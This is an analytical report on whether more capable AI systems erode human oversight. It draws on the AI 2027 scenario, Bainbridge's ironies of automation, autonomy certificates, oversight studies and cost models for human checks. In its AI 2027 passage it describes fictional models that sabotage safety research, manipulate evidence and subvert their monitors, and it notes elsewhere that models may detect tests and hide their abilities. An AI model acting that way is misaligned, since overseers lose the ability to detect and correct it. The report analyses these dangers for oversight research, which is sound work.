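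Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments may also become less inclined to protect people's influence. States serve their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would need them less, and AI companies could use their growing wealth to shape its policies. People would also have less reason to learn skills that machines were about to take over, which would presumably leave fewer people able to check the machines' work.

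However, losing influence over institutions is different from losing oversight of an AI system. A company could check everything its AI produced and still employ hardly anyone. The loss of influence is also largely a prediction. Labour has received about 60 per cent of US GDP for over a century, by Kulveit and colleagues' own figures.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions another assumption, that technical progress will continue without interruption. Several accounts of gradual disempowerment make this assumption, and the competition argument relies on it too. If systems stopped getting faster and more accurate, the relative cost of checking them would stop rising.

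### How the argument works inside a forecast

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, imagine a race between OpenBrain, a fictional American AI company, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, one of the scenario's authors explains that they wanted it to be as plausible as possible for a story with that much detail. They didn't expect every event to happen. Oversight weakens in stages:

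| Time in the story | What happens to oversight | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| From 2025 | Users gradually stop approving small purchases by their AI assistants. | The assistants become reliable and people trust them. |
| April 2027 | People need several days to double-check one day of work by a model called Agent-3. An older model helps them. | Agent-3 works too fast. |
| June 2027 | Most of OpenBrain's staff can no longer contribute usefully, and some do harm by micromanaging. | The models know more than the staff. |
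| September 2027 | Agent-3 finds signs that its successor, Agent-4, is sabotaging safety research, but struggles to oversee it. | Agent-4 is more capable than its monitors. |
| October 2027 | A committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. | DeepCent is two months behind. |
| November 2027 | OpenBrain gives Agent-5 more autonomy and leaves most of the monitoring to the outdated Agent-2. | Officials want to beat China, better monitors cost more, and Agent-5 manipulates the evidence. |
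| 2028 | Agent-5 still needs permission for major decisions, but officials almost always give it. | Officials trust Agent-5, which has also subverted the monitoring. |

Competition explains less of the loss of oversight than the argument suggests. It decides the October vote and encourages OpenBrain to give Agent-5 more freedom. But small purchases stop needing approval because people trust the models, and people lose track of the later models because they are too fast and too capable. OpenBrain keeps formal oversight throughout and even gains a committee, but the oversight stops being effective.

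In the scenario's alternative ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain restricts Agent-4, brings in outside researchers and eventually shuts the model down. Its replacement, Safer-1, speeds up AI research about 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4, but people can follow its reasoning. So even in *AI 2027*, capability doesn't determine how much oversight there is, since both endings start with the same model and diverge on the outcome of one committee vote.

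The slower ending does support the competition argument in one respect. Caution shrinks OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent, and the US government protects that lead by effectively closing five rival American projects and selling OpenBrain most of their computing power. The scenario shows how many separate assumptions a forecaster has to make to get from better models to a loss of control, though it can't show that competition would have the effects it describes.

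### What would count against the view

Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters "may slow or stop" the adoption of agents, but maintains that "the pressure will always be there". Oversight could continue indefinitely without refuting that claim, because a defender could always reply that the pressure hasn't removed it yet. To be testable, the claim has to specify an industry and a period.

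The fairest test of this view would be in an industry that suits it well, where several firms compete, errors have minor consequences, no law requires checks, and the AI systems have been improving for years. If firms there still put as much effort as before into checking each job of a given difficulty, and the most careful firms had not lost customers to the others, the view would be wrong about that industry. It would also be hard to believe about industries where errors have more serious consequences.

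If firms stopped approving each step but kept monitoring and reviewing the systems, that would support only the narrower claim that competition removes approval. To support the broader claim that competition removes oversight, researchers would also have to find that firms had reduced monitoring and review, and that those firms had gained an advantage over firms that hadn't.

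## The view that autonomy is a design choice

Opponents of the competition argument think that developers choose how much autonomy a system has, and that developers and their customers often have good reasons to choose less than the system could handle. The competition argument implies instead that developers have little real choice about oversight.

### Reasons to choose a level

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy doesn't have to be "an inevitable consequence of increasing agent capability". They describe five user roles, from operator to observer, that a developer can choose from, and suggest when each makes sense. An agent that acts only on request suits high-stakes expert work, where mistakes have serious consequences and someone must be legally accountable for them. An agent that shares the work suits people who want to learn, since they won't learn a language if a program does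 all the translating. An agent that stops only when it is stuck suits long runs of minor decisions.

They think the risks of full autonomy may outweigh its benefits in most cases. One exception is a closed environment, such as a simulation, where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world. Another is work so complex that a user's contributions would make the result worse. The second exception could grow if better models take on work that fewer users understand. More jobs would then qualify for full autonomy, and autonomy would rise with capability even if developers chose carefully.

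A developer can also restrict an agent without making it ask permission more often. Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Agency depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent whose only tool is a calculator could do little harm even unsupervised. An agent with access to a company's email and bank account could do a great deal, so its developer might have it consult a user often. Removing its access to the bank account would also make it safer, without taking up the user's time.

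### Autonomy certificates

Customers and other developers can't easily tell what level of autonomy a developer has chosen. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, digital documents that state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, prompts and tools in a given environment. The procedure would work like this:

1. The developer submits a working agent and an "autonomy case", which presents evidence that the agent will act at a particular level and no higher. It resembles a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use.
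2. An outside body, such as a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, tests the agent privately.
3. If the agent stays within the level, the body issues a certificate. If not, the developer revises the agent or the case.
4. If the agent's specifications or environment change, the developer has to renew the certificate, though minor updates could go through faster.

The renewal rule works against coupling. A better model would invalidate the old certificate, so its release would bring more scrutiny at first.

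Certification at a low level of autonomy wouldn't guarantee much protection. Feng and colleagues imagine one agent that can earn money entirely by itself and another that needs a user's approval. The second has less autonomy, but if the user can approve with a single click, the two pose similar risks. Their definition of a user also includes other AI systems, so an agent could hold a certificate for frequent consultation without ever consulting a person.

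### Why firms might keep control

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argue that firms and regulators have their own reasons to be cautious. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed economies but remained tools under human control. They also distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products and adopting those products, because each moves at its own speed. In safety-critical fields, they argue, adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do because institutions, organisations and regulators slow it.

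Electrification is their main historical case. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric one. They had to redesign their buildings and production lines around the new source of power, and the productivity gains took about 40 years to arrive. A more recent example is a tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers found that it missed two thirds of cases. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation based on the same work, Narayanan notes that evaluating a model doesn't show whether a product will be useful.

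However, slow adoption isn't the same as oversight. A hospital that hasn't bought a diagnostic system isn't supervising it, and might supervise it badly after buying it. The history of electricity is evidence that greater capability won't quickly lead to greater autonomy, but it doesn't show how people will oversee AI systems once they have them.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that businesses have an incentive to keep AI under control because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth using. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying what AI systems should do and monitoring them. They point out that when machines took over manual labour, many factory jobs shifted to operating and supervising the machines. People can also control a system without watching everything it does, for example by restricting its access, auditing its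 records and installing circuit breakers that halt it when something goes wrong.

The factory comparison has a weakness, because power looms couldn't supervise each other, whereas AI systems can to some extent. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading developers increasingly use AI for internal oversight, including safety evaluations, and warns that people may struggle to understand and verify the resulting arrangement. Work could therefore shift towards supervision without people doing much of the supervising.

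### High automation with high human control

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argues that more automation does not have to mean less human control. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he replaced Sheridan and Verplank's single scale with two dimensions, one for computer automation and one for human control. A piano has little automation and gives its player a lot of control. An airbag has the opposite combination, since it inflates too quickly for anyone to approve it first.

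A digital camera has high levels of both automation and human control. It sets the focus and exposure and compensates for a shaky hand, all of which used to take skill or equipment. The photographer still frames the picture, sees a preview, chooses the moment and can delete the result. Automation has arguably increased the photographer's control, because more people can now get the picture they want.

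A single function can be automated and still be under the photographer's control. Many phones set the exposure automatically, then let the photographer override it by dragging a slider to brighten or darken the picture. This is a counterexample for a critic who could object that the camera and the photographer have merely divided the job, with only one of them controlling each function.

This arrangement works because a photographer can judge a picture at a glance and take another with almost no effort. But someone who can't tell whether an agent has filled in a tax return correctly has little control over it, even if the software lets them edit every box. Shneiderman's claim is right about many products, but how far it applies to AI agents depends on how easily users can judge and undo the agents' work.

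### Capable systems that do not act alone

Some researchers want to build limits on autonomy into the structure of AI systems, so that the limits depend less on settings someone can change. K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes providing advanced AI as a collection of services, each doing a bounded task with bounded resources. A superhuman translation service would need to know a great deal about the world, but its job would end when it delivered the translation.

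Drexler applies the same idea to AI research. Some services could help design, train and test others, so progress could become very fast without a single general agent directing it. People would decide which services to develop and what to use them for. On this account, even superintelligence doesn't have to be an agent with long-term goals of its own.

However, bounded services can add up to an autonomous system. A company might use one service to find suppliers, another to negotiate with them and a third to pay them, with an employee passing work from one to the next. If the company replaced the employee with a short script, each service would be as bounded as before, but together they would spend money unsupervised.

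Yoshua Bengio, whose remark at the India summit linked autonomy to reduced oversight, has proposed separating capability from agency more completely. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with several colleagues, describes a "Scientist AI" with two main parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect how uncertain the theories are. The system would be built to understand the world but would have no goals to pursue in it.

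Scientists could use such a system to develop hypotheses. It could also act as a guardrail for ordinary agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm, and blocking the action if that probability exceeded a threshold.

The guardrail would reintroduce autonomy, since an agent would be acting and another AI system would be checking it. People would choose the threshold but wouldn't need to see each decision. Someone could also turn the question-answering system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and having a program carry out the answers. Scientist AI would allow great capability with little autonomy, but its operators would still have to want that combination. Gwern's objection to tool AI applies here too, because operators who wanted faster results would have a reason to automate acting on the system's answers.

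### Limits that do not loosen with capability

Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face go further than Feng and colleagues. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), they argue that developers should never choose the highest level of autonomy, at which a system can write and run its own code without human constraints.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risks to people increase as users hand over more control. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the error by comparing the warning with other systems. A more capable computer might have raised fewer false alarms, but a single one could have been catastrophic if nobody had checked it. Mitchell and colleagues are more favourable towards agents that keep some human control, so their position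 is compatible with a good deal of automation.

This is an argument that developers should avoid full autonomy. It offers little reassurance that they will, because the argument would be unnecessary if they were sure to do so.

Microsoft has drafted a less absolute commitment for its own models. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the overriding objective of the company's Humanist Code of Conduct is for people to keep meaningful control over AI. The draft forbids models to evade human oversight. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than get around the rules to complete it.

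A company that trained its models this way would give up some performance for control, which firms can't risk doing if the competition argument is right. As of September 2026, Microsoft wasn't yet using the principles in training. It planned to revise them after a public consultation and apply them to models from 2027. Even a model that follows the code perfectly will need supervision, because its acceptance of correction is of little use if nobody notices that it needs correcting.

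### Autonomy that a system has to earn

The Singapore Consensus takes a graduated approach, in which organisations relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. Human oversight is one of its ten principles for managing agents. The others include giving an agent only the access it needs, keeping records that auditors can inspect, and making sure people can interrupt it.

Under this approach, people do give better systems more autonomy, so capability and autonomy look coupled in the overall trend. But this coupling is a policy that an organisation has adopted and can reverse, and it makes greater autonomy conditional on evidence that the system is reliable at the job in question. Solving harder mathematics problems isn't evidence that a new model will pay invoices more accurately.

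Gathering that evidence can take a while. Suppose a firm will stop approving an agent's payments once it is 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in a thousand is wrong. If the error rate were exactly one in a thousand, and errors occurred independently, the probability of *n* correct payments in a row would be:

0.999ⁿ

This falls below 5 per cent when *n* reaches about 3,000, so the firm needs roughly 3,000 correct payments in a row. An agent that makes 100 payments each working day could make that many in six weeks. An agent that negotiates two company mergers a year would take 1,500 years, so the firm would have to rely on other evidence or keep approving its decisions. The calculation also depends on whoever approves the payments noticing a wrong one.

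When the firm installs a new model, the 3,000 payments are evidence about the old one. A strict version of the policy would require approval again after every major upgrade, so a firm that upgraded every month would never finish the test.

Tests before deployment could shorten the wait, but their results may be misleading. The Singapore Consensus calls for evaluations that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, because such a model might hide dangerous abilities or bad intentions. It also calls for benchmarks that better predict reliability in real use. Until researchers have these, a firm could follow a graduated policy exactly and still give an agent too much freedom.

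### Whether a market would sustain the choice

The main objection to the design view comes from the competition argument, since a developer that chooses to limit its agent's autonomy may not be able to keep those limits in a competitive market. Impatient customers can switch to a rival's agent or to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The Singapore Consensus estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, and notes that people can use them without oversight. A customer who dislikes a leading developer's restrictions may only have to wait a few months for a comparable model without them.

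Narayanan and Kapoor accept that firms often compete by cutting safety. Their examples include American steamboats, mines, meatpacking plants and garment factories. They argue that firms do this when they can make other people bear the cost of accidents, and stop when regulation makes the firms bear it. Steamboat boilers killed passengers for more than three decades before Congress passed an effective law in 1852 that had inspectors test boilers and license pilots and engineers.

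The steamboat example shows that competition doesn't always decide the outcome, but also that regulators can take a long time to respond. The comparison works best for ordinary commercial accidents, which happen often enough for a government to learn from them. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, and no regulator has authority over rival armies.

Regulation can also require oversight regardless of how good a system is. ConductAtlas' *Microsoft Responsible AI Principles* notes that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to human review of automated decisions on request. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A bank that buys a more accurate credit-scoring model must still honor it. But the law guarantees a review only to people who ask for one, so most decisions may go unchecked.

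Liability gives firms a financial reason to prevent errors. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The award was only about 800 Canadian dollars, but a firm whose agent made the same mistake with thousands of customers would have good reason to check the agent's answers.

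Liability works less well for the largest harms. A firm with $10 million in assets can't pay for a $1 billion disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent one. Liability also doesn't favour human oversight as such. If an unsupervised system causes fewer accidents than a supervised one, a firm that has to pay for accidents will remove the supervisor.

Narayanan and Kapoor observe that driverless car companies with better safety practices have done better commercially. Uber sold its self-driving unit after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian, and Cruise lost its permits in California after a serious accident and later shut down its robotaxi business. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, became the market leader. These companies are too few to establish that safety caused success, and they also differed in their technology and funding. Even if safety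 did cause Waymo's success, the market rewarded it for removing the human driver carefully and didn't reward any company for keeping one.

Customers may demand control before regulators or courts do. The Singapore Consensus lists worries about reliability and security among the main obstacles to adopting agents, which suggests that developers could win business by making agents easier to supervise. It also reports that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and its derivatives became the fastest-growing open-source projects in history, so many users were willing to try autonomous agents while those worries remained. A hospital or bank has more to lose than a hobbyist and will probably be more demanding. But it wants an agent that doesn't make expensive mistakes, and it will pay for human oversight only while that is the best way to get one.

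## The view that oversight survives in name and loses its effect

According to the competition argument, firms will drop human checks, and according to the design view, they can keep them. A firm might also keep a check that no longer works. An employee could click the same button for years while catching fewer and fewer mistakes. On this view, both sides are wrong to count how many checks a firm carries out, because that number doesn't show how many errors the checks catch.

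In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how often people checked a coding agent's work and how often they fixed its defects. They gave 36 people short Python tasks to complete with the agent. In some tasks, the agent's code had a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks supplied with the task. In one, the code was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Participants did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 tasks with hidden defects, but fixed only 28 of the defects. Many just reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. In 79 per cent of the cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

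The tasks were short and the researchers planted the defects, so the 39 per cent catch rate is weak evidence about everyday programming. The researchers also didn't compare a better agent with a worse one, so the experiment doesn't show that people catch less as agents improve. The best-known argument that they do is much older than AI agents.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial plants where operators had gone from controlling a process by hand to watching a computer control it. Designers often saw operators as unreliable and tried to remove them, but left them the tasks that designers couldn't work out how to automate, which usually included dealing with emergencies.

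Operators then lost the practice they needed for those emergencies. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may be a beginner again. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people build it by acting and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned their skills through manual control, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills.

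An operator usually has to take over because something has gone wrong, so the job needs more skill than normal. The operator also starts without a clear idea of what the process is doing. Manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process.

Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Even highly motivated people can't effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An automatic alarm can alert them to problems, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Finally, Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" for operators to judge a computer's decisions when the computer was installed because it makes better decisions than they do.

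The crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009, which killed all 228 people on board, involved several of these problems. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts that ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, and the pilots had to take over from the autopilot. Two of the three pilots had done most of their flying in Airbus planes, where pilots spend more time monitoring than flying. One pilot pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The remedy was to lower the nose, and the plane was high enough to recover. But the nose was now so high that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

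### Why a better system sharpens the ironies

If a plant's controls fail every week, its operators get about 50 emergencies a year to practise on. If an upgrade cuts failures to one every two years, an operator will face about 15 in a 30-year career. Those 15 will probably be unusual, because the improved controls can handle the common ones. The operator also sits through far more uneventful hours, and the computer's decisions may be harder to judge. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training operators.

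A more capable system can still be safer overall, even if its operator catches a smaller share of its errors. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 1,000 jobs and its operator catches 80 of them. An improved version makes 20 errors, but the operator is out of practice and catches two. Uncaught errors fall from 20 to 18. They would have fallen to four if the operator had kept catching 80 per cent, so the loss of skill has cancelled most of the improvement. Elish accepts that automation has made flying significantly safer overall.

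Bainbridge's argument is strongest when an operator has only seconds or minutes to act. She points out that the system can shut itself down if stopping is simple and cheap. She also thought that people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't under time pressure. An engineer reviewing an agent's code the next morning has time to think and can run the program repeatedly. But that engineer may still be out of practice, and may be judging work that they couldn't have done themselves.

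### How supervising agents could wear people down

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. Its central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". Margaret Mitchell also led the 2025 paper against developing fully autonomous agents.

Someone using an agent has to do their own work and supervise the agent at the same time. The agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them, and may ask for approval so often that the user stops paying attention. The user also does less of the underlying work and becomes worse at judging it. Someone who learns a job with an agent may never acquire the skill. Mitchell and colleagues support this with research on complacency and skill loss, and with users' accounts of struggling to stay engaged.

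The paper also describes how poor oversight could affect the agents themselves. Developers often train models on people's reactions. If tired users approve anything that reads smoothly, and developers count each approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Such output would make later users less careful, and their approvals would go into the next round of training. This loop is still a hypothesis. The paper has evidence for parts of it, such as users' preference for models that agree with them, but no documented case of the whole cycle.

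The paper recommends using several remedies together, including these:

| Remedy | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Committing first | The overseer records a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation. |
| Gates | The agent can't take a consequential step until the overseer has explicitly verified it. |
| Batch review | The agent completes a unit of work, then presents all the changes together. |
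| Planted errors | The employer adds known mistakes to the agent's work and counts how many the overseer catches. |
| Unaided practice | Overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI. |
| Breaks and rotation | Overseers rest, or switch between tasks, before their attention fades. |
| Separate roles | Nobody approves work that they would personally benefit from approving. |

The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues offers some support for planting errors and telling people what they missed. Participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting three more. They then fixed 51 per cent of the hidden defects, up from 28 per cent. They did extra checking in about the same share of tasks as before, but their checks were better aimed. Some of the gain may have come from practice, which the experiment couldn't rule out because every participant got the feedback.

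Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to make a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Distrust is a serious problem in a control room, where an operator may override the automation when it is right. It matters less when people review finished work, because some distrust is useful there and the employer can afterwards remove any errors planted to keep reviewers alert.

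The other remedies have drawbacks too. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance, and that measuring how well overseers perform is a form of workplace surveillance. Unaided practice also takes time that a competitor might spend on more output. If the remedies work, oversight can keep its effect as systems improve, provided firms accept these drawbacks.

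### Rules that require a human

Laws often require human oversight without requiring evidence that it works. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, a restriction an agency can avoid by having someone sign off on each decision. Fourteen emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement but didn't define it precisely.

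Green argues that most research finds people bad at overseeing algorithms. They often override an algorithm when it is right, and they also follow wrong advice. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were.

Green also argues that these rules can do harm by making a flawed system seem acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, as long as the judges used their own discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed it without the program's score. Green finds this reasoning circular. A judge has no reason to look at a score that can't change the sentence. If the score can change it, the court was relying on judges to correct the score's errors, which Green's evidence suggests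 they do badly.

Green would make government agencies show that human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. They would have to test the oversight in experiments, eventually with the kind of staff who would use the algorithm, and then get public approval.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the research on human oversight as mixed and cites cases in which operators caught a machine's errors. Green also mentions a case in which child welfare workers in Allegheny County overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. These cases weaken the claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but there is still reason to test whether a particular group of people can.

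Many of Green's examples involve crude systems. Detroit's police chief, for instance, said the city's facial recognition software was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Oversight can therefore fail even when a system isn't very capable. If people were never much good at checking these systems, improvements in the systems didn't cause the failure. Green's evidence shows that oversight can exist only in name, but explaining why it would get worse as systems improve requires an argument like Bainbridge's.

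### The moral crumple zone

An ineffective check can still be useful to the organisation that keeps it, because there is someone to blame when the system fails. Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person absorbs the blame for an accident they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology.

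One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, when the reactor was losing water through a jammed valve. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room gave the operators misleading information about the water level, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes having the right information from noticing it. More attentive operators would still have lacked a direct reading of the water level.

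After the Air France crash, news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus had already begun replacing the faulty type of sensor. In Detroit, police arrested an innocent man because of a false facial recognition match. According to Green, the police chief and the companies behind the software all blamed the investigators.

The operator doesn't always take the blame. In the 1980s, faulty software caused a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 to give several patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer was held responsible. Investigators had months to establish that the software was at fault before the accidents became widely known.

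Moral crumple zones complicate the competition argument. A firm under pressure to cut costs might keep a cheap, hurried human check because it partly protects the firm from blame. So the fact that an industry still uses human sign-off isn't good evidence that anyone there is catching errors.

### Whether oversight has decayed or moved

People who stop watching an agent may be checking it in other ways. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers. The developers rarely watched their agents work, but they wrote standing instructions and lists of forbidden actions, agreed plans with the agent, divided the work into small pieces that they could test, and reviewed the results. This may be better than watching, because a developer can correct a bad design in a plan before the agent has built anything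 on it.

However, some developers treated an agreed plan as a reliable guide to what the agent had done, and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One developer, who hadn't known the programming language Go a month earlier, had released a feature written in it after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and interviews can't show how many errors got through.

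To distinguish decay from relocation, a firm needs to know the catch rate of the whole arrangement, meaning the share of errors that at least one check catches in time to prevent harm. Timing matters because, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, an agent that asks about an irreversible action after taking it is only notifying the user. If there are three checks with catch rates *a*, *b* and *c*, and each is equally good at catching the errors that the others miss, the total is:

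whole catch rate = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *c*)

Suppose an employee who approves every action catches 60 per cent of an agent's errors. The firm replaces these approvals with a review of the plan that catches 20 per cent, automated tests that catch 50 per cent and a final review that catches 30 per cent. Together, these checks catch 72 per cent. But if the final reviewer only confirms that the tests passed, that review catches nothing new and the total drops to 60 per cent. If the tests are also poor and catch only 30 per cent, the total is 44 per cent, yet the number of approvals is zero in all three cases.

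The firm could plant the same errors before and after a change. If its staff gave fewer approvals but the arrangement caught at least as many errors, oversight would have moved. It would have decayed if the procedure stayed the same but the catch rate fell. The firm would also need to examine a random sample of finished work closely, to estimate how many of the new model's real errors were getting through. A better model may make subtler mistakes, which are harder to catch even for people who are as skilled as before.

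A measure of whether oversight works would have to count false alarms as well as caught errors, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies AI systems that check other AI systems' work, treats a checker's ability to tell good work from bad separately from its readiness to reject work. It argues that giving these checkers a more detailed record of the work can make them reject more of it, including correct work.

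Measuring an AI system together with its human reviewers can also reveal differences that the model's test scores don't show. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76 per cent reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent.

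A single measurement could still come too early to detect a decline in oversight. The developers who now write plans and tests learned to judge code by writing it, but their replacements may not have learned that way.

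## When a human check is worth its cost

Competition gives firms a reason to drop a human check only when the check costs more than it saves. A simple calculation can show whether it does. The model below and its dollar figures were invented for this report to illustrate that calculation.

Suppose a firm uses an AI agent to prepare purchase orders and can pay someone to check each order before it goes out. Four quantities matter:

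- *p* is the probability that the agent gets an order wrong.
- *q* is the catch rate, the share of those errors that the reviewer finds and corrects.
- *L* is the loss from an error that gets through.
- *r* is the cost of one check.

Without a check, the firm expects to lose *p* × *L* on each order. A check prevents a share *q* of that loss, so it pays when:

*p* × *q* × *L* > *r*

Dividing both sides by *q* × *L* gives the break-even error rate, below which the check costs more than it saves:

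break-even *p* = *r* / (*q* × *L*)

With a check that costs $20, the calculation can go either way as the agent improves:

| Situation | *p* | *q* | *L* | Saving per check | Break-even error rate | Does the check pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent, small orders | 10% | 0.6 | $1,000 | $60 | 3.3% | Yes |
| Better agent, small orders | 1% | 0.6 | $1,000 | $6 | 3.3% | No |
| Better agent, large orders | 1% | 0.6 | $10,000 | $60 | 0.33% | Yes |
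| Better agent, large orders, tired reviewer | 1% | 0.15 | $10,000 | $15 | 1.3% | No |

The firm drops the check when it upgrades the agent but still gives it only small orders. This is coupling, and it is sensible because the expected loss without a check has fallen from $100 to $10 an order. Once the firm lets the agent handle large orders, the check is worth its cost again, even though the agent's capability hasn't changed.

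With the tired reviewer, the firm drops the check even though it expects to lose $100 on each order, the same as it would have lost with the original agent and no check. An outsider who saw only that the firm had stopped checking couldn't tell whether errors had come to cost little or the reviewer had become ineffective. Restoring the catch rate to 0.6 would be worth $45 an order. If the firm can't do that, it should consider whether automating large orders is worth an expected loss of $100 on each.

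Twenty dollars is a low price for expert review. In *GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks, experts took an average of 109 minutes to assess a piece of the model's work, at a cost of $86. If the reviewer catches 60 per cent of errors, a review at that price breaks even at an error rate of about 14 per cent when an error costs $1,000 and 1.4 per cent when it costs $10,000.

A firm can also go wrong by relying on an average error rate. Suppose the better agent is wrong on 0.1 per cent of routine orders and 9.1 per cent of unusual ones, and one small order in ten is unusual. Its average error rate on small orders is still 1 per cent, which seems too low to justify checking them. But checking an unusual order saves about $55, so the firm should check those and let the rest through.

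An experiment on fact-checking supports this kind of sorting. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) had people classify statements as true or false, sometimes after seeing an AI system's estimate. When the AI was confident, people would have been more accurate if they had simply followed it. The best policy automated those cases and gave people the uncertain ones. The experiment used GPT-4o, and the researchers later estimated what would happen with a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. People's share of the cases would shrink greatly but remain substantial, and involving them would be only negligibly better than full automation. The task and the consequences of a mistake stayed the same in this comparison, as they do in the small-order example.

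### Choosing how long to check

A reviewer can also check less without stopping altogether. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which each extra minute finds less. The chance of finding an error within *V* minutes is:

1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*)

Here *κ* is the average time it takes to find an existing error. In Lijo's example, *κ* is five minutes, repairing an error caught in time takes ten minutes, and dealing with one that slips through takes 600 minutes. A reviewer who wants to minimise total time should then stop checking when the error rate falls below about 0.85 per cent. Above that threshold, the best checking time depends on the logarithm of the error rate. If the system's error rate falls from 20 per cent to 2 per cent, the best checking time falls from about 16 minutes to 4.

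Until checking stops, a better system makes the work faster but no more accurate. The share of finished work with an error stays at 0.85 per cent because the reviewer's shorter checks cancel out the system's improvement. The exact cancellation depends on the shape of the search curve, and other curves give somewhat different results.

Reviewers act on their estimate of the error rate, which may be wrong. In the same example, someone who thinks a system is ten times more reliable than it is can appear to save 12 minutes a task, but loses about 33 minutes overall once someone has dealt with the extra errors. Someone who underrates the system by the same factor loses only seven minutes. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) reaches a related result in a theoretical model. A better AI system improves joint performance if people judge it accurately, but can make joint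 performance worse if they overrate it.

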